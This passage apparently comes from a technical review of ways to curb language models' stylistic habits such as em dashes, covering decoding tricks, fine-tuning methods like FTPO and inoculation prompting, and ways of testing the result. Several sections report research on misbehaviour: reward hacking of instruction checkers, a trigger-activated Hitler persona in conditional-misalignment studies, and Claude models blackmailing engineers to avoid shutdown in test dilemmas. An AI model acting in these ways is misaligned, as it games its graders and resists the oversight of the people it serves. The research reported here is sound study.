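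In argumentative essays, the best of six drafts still contained 29.1 corrections per 10,000 words, more than twice the human rate of about 12. Selection works well only when violations are already rare, because the model has to write a good draft at least some of the time. If em dashes fall at random and an essay contains m of them on average, the chance that it contains none is e^(−m). Under Freeburg's explicit ban, GPT-4.1 averaged about 3.9 em dashes in a 1,000-word essay, so only about 2% of its essays would have none, and six attempts would produce at least one such essay just 12% of the time. If the average were 0.5, six attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

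Boggia also had a second pass rewrite each draft affirmatively, which reduced the count to zero in all three genres. Rewriting lets the model work on a violation that is already in the draft. It can still fail, as with the forum sentence that kept its dash after the rewrite, so a program should also check the revised text.

These trials are small and lack significance tests, and the same detector both chose the winning drafts and scored them. When Boggia compared the detector with human annotators, it found only about half of the corrections they had marked. Selection may therefore favour drafts whose corrections the detector misses, and the rewritten texts may also contain missed corrections. This problem doesn't apply to em dashes, because a program can find every one. Boggia also argues that a model should match the human rate of corrections for the genre rather than aim for zero, because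 some corrections clarify an argument.

Rewriting every draft roughly doubles the amount of text the model generates, but a developer can reduce this by rewriting only the drafts that fail a check. Rewriting is probably enough for reports or product descriptions, which nobody sees until they are finished. It suits live chat less well because the user would have to wait for the revision.

### Amplifying the instruction

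Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen an instruction while the model is writing. At each step, they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then draw the next token from

softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

Here z_sys and z_def are the logits under the developer's prompt and the generic prompt, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. This method is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing two sets of predictions. At α = 0, the model decodes normally under the developer's prompt.

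Suppose the next token can only be an em dash or a comma, and a ban on em dashes in the system prompt lowers the dash's logit from 3 to 1.5.

| Setting | Em dash logit | Comma logit | Probability of the em dash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Ban, α = 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 38% |
| Ban, α = 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Ban, α = 2 | −1.5 | 2 | 3% |

In this example, the strength of the ban, b, is 1.5, and the method multiplies it by 1 + α. DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public, went from 8.66 em dashes per 1,000 words to 1.57 under Freeburg's bans. If the bans worked equally well at every opening, an α of 1 would reduce the rate to about 0.3. But the method would not help at openings where a ban has no effect, and it would make the forbidden word even more likely where a ban backfires, as happened on some of Rana's prompts.

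Dong and colleagues tested five open models but did not test any of them on a punctuation ban. The table shows their results on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, and on school mathematics problems that the models had to answer as a weak or a strong student. Each cell gives the percentage of instructions followed or problems solved at α = 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | IFEval, strict scoring | Weak student | Strong student |
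|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 | 88.0 → 46.5 → 30.0 | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 | 91.0 → 31.5 → 11.0 | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 | 94.5 → 44.5 → 21.5 | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 | 43.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 | 19.0 → 13.0 → 10.5 | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 |

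Without amplification, Qwen-2.5-14B barely followed the instruction to be a weak student and solved 91% of the problems. At α = 2, it solved 11%. Some of that drop may be general damage, because the same setting also lowered the strong student's score by 17 points. The result at α = 1 is more convincing, since the weak student's score fell by almost 60 points and the strong student's by only 2.5.

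The gains on IFEval are smaller. Dong and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.2 points at α = 1, but the figures in the table average 3.1, and more than half of that comes from Llama. At α = 2, every model except Llama scored lower than it had without amplification. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with an α between 0.5 and 1.

The method also made scores depend less on the prompt's wording. Across five versions of the IFEval system prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B's scores ranged from about 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% at α = 1. In the test closest to style, models had to write like people of different ages. Qwen-2.5-14B's text missed the target reading level by 3.4 school grades on average at α = 0 and by 1.8 at α = 2.

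Amplification strengthens every effect of the system prompt, including unwanted ones. When Llama was told to answer questions in only one field, raising α from 0 to 1 increased its refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but it also reduced the share of on-topic questions it accepted from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues largely avoided this by replacing the generic prompt in the contrast with one that asked for the unwanted behaviour. Llama then accepted 98% of on-topic questions at α = 1, though it refused only 44% of off-topic ones. For em dashes, the equivalent would be to contrast a prompt that bans them with one that asks for many.

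Contrastive decoding suits a model that responds too weakly to an instruction, provided the developer can accept about twice the computation. It also requires the model's logits. OpenAI doesn't return token probabilities for GPT-6.2, so outside developers can't use the method on that model.

### Blocking the phrase

Blocking the token is simpler when the habit involves a single character. To block the em dash, the software sets its logit to minus infinity at every step, which makes its probability zero and adds almost no computation. The software also has to block any tokens that combine the dash with a space or other characters, and the model can still use a double hyphen instead.

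In the Taboo study *Don't Say It!*, blocking the forbidden words and related words raised the share of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions that followed the rules from 91.2% with a prompt alone to 98.5%. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning on, the share fell from 97.4% to 92.3%. Nearly all the failures under blocking were descriptions that contained the target word itself, which the software had not blocked.

Phrases are harder to block than characters. A model may write "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", so blocking the first token would also remove "cat", "category" and anything else that starts with it. The Antislop sampler, which Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Antislop*, waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

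p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. A filter then removes candidates that are much less probable than the leading one. If the model picks the same token again, the sampler lets it through, which prevents an endless loop.

In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. When the word comes up, its probability is 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", and the filter removes any candidate with less than a tenth of the top candidate's probability, so the essay remains about tapestries. With s = 0.5, "tapestry" would fall to about 0.00001, the filter would remove it, and the user would get an essay about murals.

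The sampler can also match sentence patterns, and it removed every "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen3 model. In tests on Gemma 3 12B with 1,000 story prompts, it eliminated up to 8,000 listed patterns, and GPT-5 rated the filtered stories slightly better than the unfiltered ones. Blocking the first tokens of the same patterns instead reduced the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

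Backtracking slows generation. Tokens generated per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a text would take about three times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, and a dozen banned phrases should cause far less delay. The sampler makes sense for a short list of phrases that must not appear and that prompting hasn't removed. For very long lists, the delay is a reason to train the model instead, which they also tried.

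The sampler resembles Gollwitzer's if-then plans more than a conditional prompt does, because a specific cue, the completed phrase, reliably triggers a specific response. But the software carries out the plan without the model learning it.

### The tendency stays in the weights

Better wording and contrastive decoding outweigh the trained tendency, while the other methods block it or discard its results. None of them changes the weights, so the tendency can return without the correction. If α is set back to 0 for Qwen-2.5-14B, the weak student again solves 91% of the problems. An instruction can also drop out of a long conversation, and another application may run the same model without the sampler.

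Hardwick's participants went back to their old key presses under a tight deadline. A model could similarly return to its old style when the correction is weak or absent, and testing only the corrected system won't show whether it does.

A correction can also become unnecessary or even harmful when the model changes. Anthropic tells developers to remove or shorten its prompt against excessive formatting when they use Claude Fable 5.1, because that model already formats less than its predecessors and the prompt can suppress structure that the text needs.

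## Retraining the model so that style follows instructions

A developer who can change the weights has to choose between training the model to hardly ever use em dashes and training it to use or avoid them as each user instructs.

In the example of the comma, the em dash and the full stop, the em dash had a 31% chance at each opening, or just under 6% with a ban. Suppose retraining lowers its logit by a further 4 in every context. The chances fall to 0.8% without the ban and 0.1% with it. An essay with a hundred openings written under the ban would then have about a 90% chance of containing no em dash, up from 0.3%. But the strength of the ban, b, would still be 2. Users who ban em dashes would be satisfied only because the model had nearly stopped using them for everyone, including users who like them. Training towards the second aim should increase b.

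### Removing a phrase where it begins

Paech and colleagues also use their backtracking sampler's corrections as training data, in a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler returns to the start of a banned phrase, the software saves the text up to that point, the token that began the phrase and several plausible alternatives. In their example, a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", a name Gemma 3 12B uses about 85,000 times as often as people do, and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya".

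Training compares only these candidates for the next token. If z_c is the logit of an alternative and z_r that of the rejected token, the alternative's lead is Δ_c = z_c − z_r. The main part of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L_pref = Σ_c w_c · ln(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ_c w_c

Here m is the target lead, and the weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to values between 0 and 1. With m = 2, an alternative that trails "Elara" by 1 has a weight of 1 and a penalty of about 3.05. When it leads by 1, the weight is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.31. When it leads by 2, the weight is 0 and that alternative no longer affects training. Two further terms penalise changes to logits. One applies to the competing tokens, but only after their logits have changed by more than a small amount. The other keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

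These limits matter because the method has to push down tokens that the model strongly prefers. In one run on Gemma, logits fell by an average of 3.9 for the rejected tokens, rose by 1.2 for the alternatives and moved by only 0.3 for the others. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cut-off at m, the writing score dropped from 68 to 20 out of 100 and the model began repeating single words.

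The next table compares FTPO with DPO trained on the same pairs. Suppression is the reduction in banned patterns, and vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model. GPT-5 judged the short stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Gemma 3 12B | Suppression | Short stories | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
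| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

With the longer list, the two methods suppressed nearly the same share of patterns, but DPO damaged the writing far more. Part of that damage came from the choice of β, which sets the penalty for drift. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising β from 0.1 to 1 kept DPO's loss of quality below 1%, but DPO then suppressed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which degraded easily, so the team trained only the model's output layer and suppressed 66% of the patterns.

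A model trained to avoid a phrase should still use it on request. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for 500-word stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times, and they report that their methods allowed the phrases. They did not test an instruction to avoid a phrase, so their results can't show whether FTPO changes b. They also did not test the em dash. It suits the method well because the rejected token would be the em dash and the alternatives would be other punctuation.

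### An adapter with adjustable strength

Boggia tried to remove the "not X but Y" pattern with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + k·BA

where A and B are narrow matrices and k sets the adapter's strength. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, whereas an adapter of rank 32 for it has only 256,000. Setting k to 0 restores the original model.

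Boggia first trained an adapter with DPO on 570 pairs of Italian answers, each with an emphatic version and a plainer one. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs, but the emphatic pattern rose from 60.3 to 68.9 instances per 10,000 words in new texts. Boggia then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the plain answers from a larger set of 797 filtered pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7.

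The contrast between the trials is harder to interpret because the second also had more data and better filtering. The rise after DPO may also be due to chance, since Boggia's unmodified models scored anywhere from about 60 to 75 in different evaluations and the trials have no significance tests. It is safer to say that DPO failed to reduce the pattern than that it made the pattern more common. The 98% drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

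Full strength removed nearly all uses of the pattern, including any that clarified an argument, so Boggia tested weaker settings. Rates are again per 10,000 words, and each genre's figure comes from twelve texts.

| Strength (k) | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argumentative essays | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
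| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Human writers use the pattern about 14 times per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 times in arguments. An adapter strength of 0.75 matches the human rate in essays but removes the pattern from speeches. At 0.25, promotional texts contained more of it than with no adapter. With two prompts per genre, that increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure each setting instead of assuming that the effect is proportional to the strength.

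The operator sets k, so a user who writes "avoid this pattern" doesn't change it unless the developer builds software that reads the request and adjusts k. Boggia checked only informally whether the adapter changed the content of the texts.

### Why ranking answers correctly may not change the writing

DPO's loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

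where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's curve, π is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose training changes the log probability of the plain answer from −100 to −105 and that of the emphatic one from −95 to −125. The difference has moved by 25 in the right direction. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08, and the model now ranks the pair correctly. But both answers have become less probable. The probability they lost has gone to other answers, and nothing in the loss prevents those from containing the pattern.

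In this example neither answer was likely to appear, since even e^−95 is practically zero. A model can therefore learn a lot about two texts it would never write without changing what it writes. Supervised fine-tuning has a simpler loss, −ln π(y⁺), which falls only when the plain answer becomes more probable. FTPO also compares alternatives, but at a point the model reached in its own writing and among tokens it might choose next. That may be why its rankings carry over into new text.

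This explanation fits Boggia's result, but Boggia did not report how the probabilities of the two kinds of answer changed. DPO can also remove phrases. It achieved 80% suppression in Gemma, using preference pairs that came from the model's own drafts and differed in a single token.

### Requesting the style during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer requests an unwanted trait during training, rather than banning it, and drops the request afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with two easily visible traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits and showed them on unrelated prompts.

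Then they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example without changing the answers. When they tested this model without the prompt, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the prompt. The resulting model answered new questions in French.

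Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its general behaviour. This could work because fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each token in a training answer with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt, the push is 0.99. If the request for Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still has to learn them.

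Two further experiments support this account. In tests with insecure code, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a similarly worded prompt without the description did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice uses capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a request for capitals, which the theory doesn't explain.

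A developer could add "You use em dashes constantly" to training examples that contain many em dashes. This would have to happen while the model is still learning from those examples, so it could prevent the habit but not remove one that already exists. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and the spread of the goblins is a reason to be cautious about extending their results to reinforcement learning.

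### When a ban brings the style back

A trait that seems to be gone may still appear with certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained this way gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the biographical answers. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training suppressed this behaviour in nine of ten runs, as long as the test had no system prompt.

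When the test included the training prompt, those models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" could also bring the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the run. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought it back too.

That last result matters most for style, because a ban on em dashes would share its key words with a prompt that asks for them. A model inoculated with "You use em dashes constantly" might avoid em dashes by default but use them when a user writes "Never use em dashes". In the terms of the habit test, its default rate would be low and its residual rate higher, which would make b negative. Nothing yet shows that this happens with punctuation. The persona results also depended on wording, since with a different training prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very close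 to the training prompt.

In a LessWrong comment, Kohonen points to a study of models that exploit flaws in how their work is graded. After inoculated training, a model still exploited these flaws almost half the time when told not to. This is closer to an overridden ban, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether inoculation weakened the ban.

Training on answers the model wrote itself seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them, and then tested whether the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, a prompt with the opposite meaning led to no harmful answers. The original training prompt still led to harmful answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the training answers. This approach also helped DeepSeek-V3.1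 but not Qwen3-32B.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter. The researchers train one adapter to show the unwanted trait and freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on the real task, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait during training, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Replacing the prompt also means that no sentence in it can become a trigger for the trait. A frozen adapter with random weights did not protect against the trait.

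In the three set-ups where the team looked for triggers, the basic version of this method added none, while inoculation prompting added many. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new ones, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. Across nine set-ups, the basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. The unwanted traits included flattery and poetic style. Variants that kept more of the wanted trait brought some triggers back.

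### Rewarding both answers to the same request

Inoculation trains the model on prompts that ask for a style, but never on prompts that forbid it. A more direct way to make style follow instructions is to train on both. The developer takes one essay task and writes two versions, one that asks for em dashes and one that bans them. A program checks each essay, giving 1 point for compliance and 0 otherwise. If p_ask is the share of essays that contain an em dash when asked and p_ban the share that contain one when forbidden, the average reward is

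½ p_ask + ½ (1 − p_ban) = ½ + ½ (p_ask − p_ban)

A model that ignores the instruction scores ½ however often it uses em dashes. The reward for following the instruction would clearly counteract a grader's small bonus for em dashes, whereas little would counteract that bonus in training where hardly any prompt mentions them.

With this design, training can still make em dashes less common in general. Suppose p_ask is 99.9% and p_ban is 30%. Dividing the odds of an em dash by about 7 in both cases changes these to 99.3% and 5.5%, which raises the reward from 0.85 to 0.97 without increasing b. To keep the default rate unchanged, the developer would need to add a third version of each task that doesn't mention em dashes, and penalize any change in how often they appear there.

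Training also needs a mixture of successes and failures. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only about 2% of essays contain no em dashes when the prompt bans them, as estimated for GPT-4.1, a group of 16 has just a 28% chance of including one, so the model would learn nothing from most groups. Giving partial credit for using fewer em dashes would solve this.

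*VerIF* (2025) suggests that models can often produce a compliant answer even if their first attempt fails. When two small models had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the share of prompts they solved at least once was more than 20% higher. Reinforcement learning can make those rare compliant answers common, although some successes over many attempts are bound to be luck.

### Does the training carry over to new constraints?

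Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with rewards of this kind, though not with paired requests and bans. They added checkable constraints to ordinary tasks and tested the models on IFBench, a set of 58 constraints that never appeared in training. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on IFBench. Many models did well on the older IFEval, perhaps because developers had trained for its 25 constraints.

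The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model improved by 19 points on constraints absent from its training data, so it learned more than a list of rules. Variety in the training prompts contributed to this. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though the test prompts never had more than three. A wider range of values, such as many different sentence limits, also often worked better than the exact range used in the test.

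Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, which trains a model on its own scored answers, using the same prompts and the same starting version of Tülu. GRPO did much better on IFEval, which tests constraints practised in training (89.7% against 79.7%), but only slightly better on IFBench, which tests new ones (30.6% against 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts out of 300).

The drop in AlpacaEval shows that this training can make responses worse overall. One trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to include certain words and highlight at least six sections. It simply repeated the required words in bold. Training a model to obey an em dash ban could encourage similar shortcuts, because a very short answer or a list of keywords also contains no em dashes. Adding a second reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval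 score but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) shows that the problem also affects recent models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when it received only a question. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checking program gave the response full marks.

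Their remedy, CALIF, checks how probable an answer would be if the prompt contained only the question. A string of digits would be very improbable. Before training, the original model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it, and the average log probabilities of their tokens, given the question alone, become a lower limit ℓ₀ and an upper limit ℓ₁. If v is the score from the checking program and ℓ is the same average for a new answer, the reward is

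- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Without the upper limit, highly predictable text, such as a repeated phrase, would score well. Across five models, rewarding constraints alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered average answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. CALIF raised the IFBench score only to 34.6 but kept quality at 4.6. A developer who wants a model to drop em dashes without writing worse essays would probably prefer CALIF.

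### Ideas from habit research

Rats that learned two responses for two different rewards stayed goal-directed even after long training. Pairing requests for a style with bans on it puts a model in a roughly similar position, because it earns its reward sometimes by using em dashes and sometimes by avoiding them. None of the training studies above tests whether this keeps a style more flexible than the same number of bans alone.

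Training a model to follow an instruction in varied contexts might also help. If familiar contexts trigger habits, someone who practises a new response in only one setting may go back to the old one elsewhere. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the constraints, but they didn't test whether practising a single ban in many contexts makes a model follow it more reliably. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model to follow an em dash ban in 10,000 essays, and another to follow it in 10,000 texts spread over essays, emails and product descriptions. If varied practice helps, the second copy should follow the ban more reliably when both write something neither has practised, such as a speech.

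Hardwick's participants fell back on the old key when the new response was not ready in time, which suggests practising the replacement until it comes quickly. For a model, this could mean training it to follow the ban with thinking turned off, so that it doesn't depend on checking a draft. FTPO comes closest to this because it trains the replacement at the point where the old phrase would begin. But it does this whether or not the phrase is banned, so it can't show whether such practice helps a model follow an instruction.

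### Training on examples or on reasons

Research on more serious problems than style suggests that training on examples close to the test may not improve behaviour elsewhere. When tested on fictional dilemmas, some older Claude models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on similar dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

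If training on examples is just as narrow for style, thousands of essays written under an em dash ban might teach a model to avoid em dashes in essays and little else. The stylistic counterpart of training on advice might be to train the model to edit other people's drafts to suit each reader's stated preferences, and to explain why those preferences matter. It is unclear whether this would make the model better at obeying a ban in its own writing, because avoiding blackmail is very different from following a punctuation rule. The two approaches would be easy to compare, since a program can count the em dashes.

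## Checking that a correction worked

A corrected model can pass the original habit test and still fail on longer texts, replace one mannerism with another, or leave out information it used to give. Two Claude models released in autumn 2026 are useful examples because their em dashes almost disappeared. Franzen reports that in articles the marketing agency Graphite generated, Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 2.92 for Opus 5.

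Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave it and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same 900 questions in English. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) that the average fell from 6.4 em dashes per reply to about one per 20 replies. The replies were also 43% shorter, but at the old density they would still have contained about 3.6 em dashes each.

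Neither test included a ban, so these are default rates and don't show how the models respond when a user forbids em dashes.

### Long texts and new genres

A correction may work only on texts like those the developer used to build it, so the tester should first measure how often the habit persists in longer outputs and in genres the developer didn't use. With GPT-4.1, for example, Freeburg's ban on em dashes removed two thirds of them from 1,000-word essays but only half from longer ones.

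A very low default rate makes this check difficult. Without a ban, a set of one hundred 1,000-word articles by Claude Opus 5.5 would contain only one or two em dashes on average, and about 22% of such sets would contain none. Finding no dashes after adding a ban therefore doesn't show whether the model followed it. A tester would need about 200,000 words of unrestricted text to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dash.

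Testing a ban on em dashes takes less text where the model is more likely to use them. The tester can ask the model to continue an article that contains many em dashes, once with the ban and once without. If em dashes are common without the ban and absent with it, the model is following the instruction. The tester can also ban something the model still does often, such as using the corrective phrases ("rather than", "not simply") that GPT-6 Astra uses at 12 times the human rate by Druck's count.

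### Asking for the style back

A correction that stops a model from using em dashes when they are banned may also stop it from using them for users who like them. Tests that only ban em dashes won't detect this, so the tester should also ask for them and check that the model uses them more often.

Suppose each essay has 50 places where a dash could go, and the model uses one in 30% of them when a user asks for many dashes. If retraining lowers the dash's logit by 3 in every context, that rate falls to 2.1%, or about one dash per essay instead of 15.

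Copying and proofreading also need a check. The tester can give the model a paragraph with several em dashes and ask it to fix only the spelling. If the dashes disappear, the correction is making the model change text it should have left alone.

### Looking for substitutes

A program can easily count double hyphens and en dashes, the most obvious substitutes for an em dash. New phrases are harder to find because the tester doesn't know what to search for.

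Graphite's analysts compared 90,000 articles by nine models with 10,000 human articles on the same topics. They looked for any word, phrase or pattern that a model overused, rather than checking a list of suspected ones. Druck reports nearly 13,000 of these "tells", of which 65% were unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

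Claude's phrases changed too. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 wrote "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. The number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. That total is a crude measure, because it counts a phrase used at twice the human rate the same as one used at a hundred times the human rate. Graphite also compared each model's overall word choice with that of human writers. Opus 5.5 was 19% closer to the human writers than Opus 5, while Astra was slightly further away than Sol.

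These figures don't show that the new phrases replaced the em dash. Successive models differ in many ways, and "rather than" usually can't replace a dash. To find real substitutes, the tester should run the same model on the same tasks with and without the correction, and see what it now writes where it used to put dashes. If the tester searches a wider range of phrases, they should confirm the findings on a second batch of texts, because comparing 5,000 phrases at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 250 by chance.

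### Changes in content and behaviour

Fable 5.2's replies differed from its predecessor's in more than punctuation. They more often gave the answer first, but their score for information richness fell from the 96th percentile to the 47th. A percentile ranks a model against others, so it doesn't measure how much information the replies lost. Still, some users may mind losing that information more than they minded the dashes.

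Han (2026) measured such side effects in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 519 Korean answers rewritten in a short, plain style. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The training did not target financial warnings or answers about social groups, but both changed.

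For the financial test, Han asked for guidance on securities and checked whether the answers included warnings that an industry body's model rules call for, such as a warning that investors may lose their principal. A strict detector found 27.6% of the applicable warnings before the style training and 6.1% after it. A looser detector found 36.4% before and 14.0% after.

Short answers leave less room for warnings, so Han told both versions how long their answers should be. At 100 or 200 characters, the two versions showed no clear difference. At 400 or 800, the style-trained version still gave fewer warnings, but the gap was only 3 to 5 percentage points instead of about 22. Assigning the length therefore reproduced most of the loss, though Han points out that this doesn't prove shorter answers caused the original drop.

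A short answer can still include the warnings if the developer trains the model to include them. Han trained another version this way, and its disclosure rate was 60 to 82 points above the original model's at every assigned length. At the 800-character setting, its median answer was also shorter, at 620 characters compared with 1,062.

Han can't confirm which model version produced which answers in any of these disclosure results, because Han's software took each model's name from its own settings. A tester can prevent this by querying the server before each test to see which model it is running.

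The same design could help explain Fable 5.2's lower information score. A tester could ask Fable 5.1 for replies as short as Fable 5.2's and compare their information scores. If the scores were similar, the shorter length would be enough to account for the loss.

Detectors also need checking again after a correction. Han's strict detector confirmed 67% of the warnings that the looser one found in the original model's answers, but only 44% of those it found in the style-trained model's answers. A developer using only one detector could mistake a change in wording for a change in content.

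Han's other test used questions about social groups that didn't include enough information to answer them, so the correct response was "unknown". The original model chose an answer anyway 18.6% of the time. Three style-trained copies did so between 19.0% and 19.9% of the time, and only the largest increase was clearly larger than chance would explain. Three control copies, trained on the same prompts with the original long answers, did so about 17% of the time. On average, the style-trained copies' rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than the control copies' rate, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6.

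Comparing the model only before and after style training would therefore have understated how much the style of the training answers mattered. Han could not tell which part of the style was responsible. Some copies were trained on long answers that had been cut to the length of the short ones. Their results fell between those of the two groups, but the cuts had also removed many hedges and clarifying questions.

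The overall share of these questions that receive a stereotyped answer is

S = A × L

where A is the share of questions the model answers and L is the share of those answers that are stereotyped. For the original model, S was 18.6% × 86.2%, or 16.0%. For one style-trained copy it was 19.9% × 86.2%, or 17.2%. A developer who looked only at L would have seen no change, although users would meet more stereotyped answers. L is also a poor guide to any underlying bias, because the two versions answered different sets of questions.

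Further training can undo part of a correction or introduce a new fault. Han trained the style-trained model further, separately for safety and for disclosure, and then measured its style again.

| | Original | After style training | Then safety training | Then disclosure training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Median length in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 | 165 | 204 |
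| Formal endings, where identifiable | 93.9% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
| Answers with stray non-Korean text | 9.1% | 4.9% | 20.7% | 6.3% |

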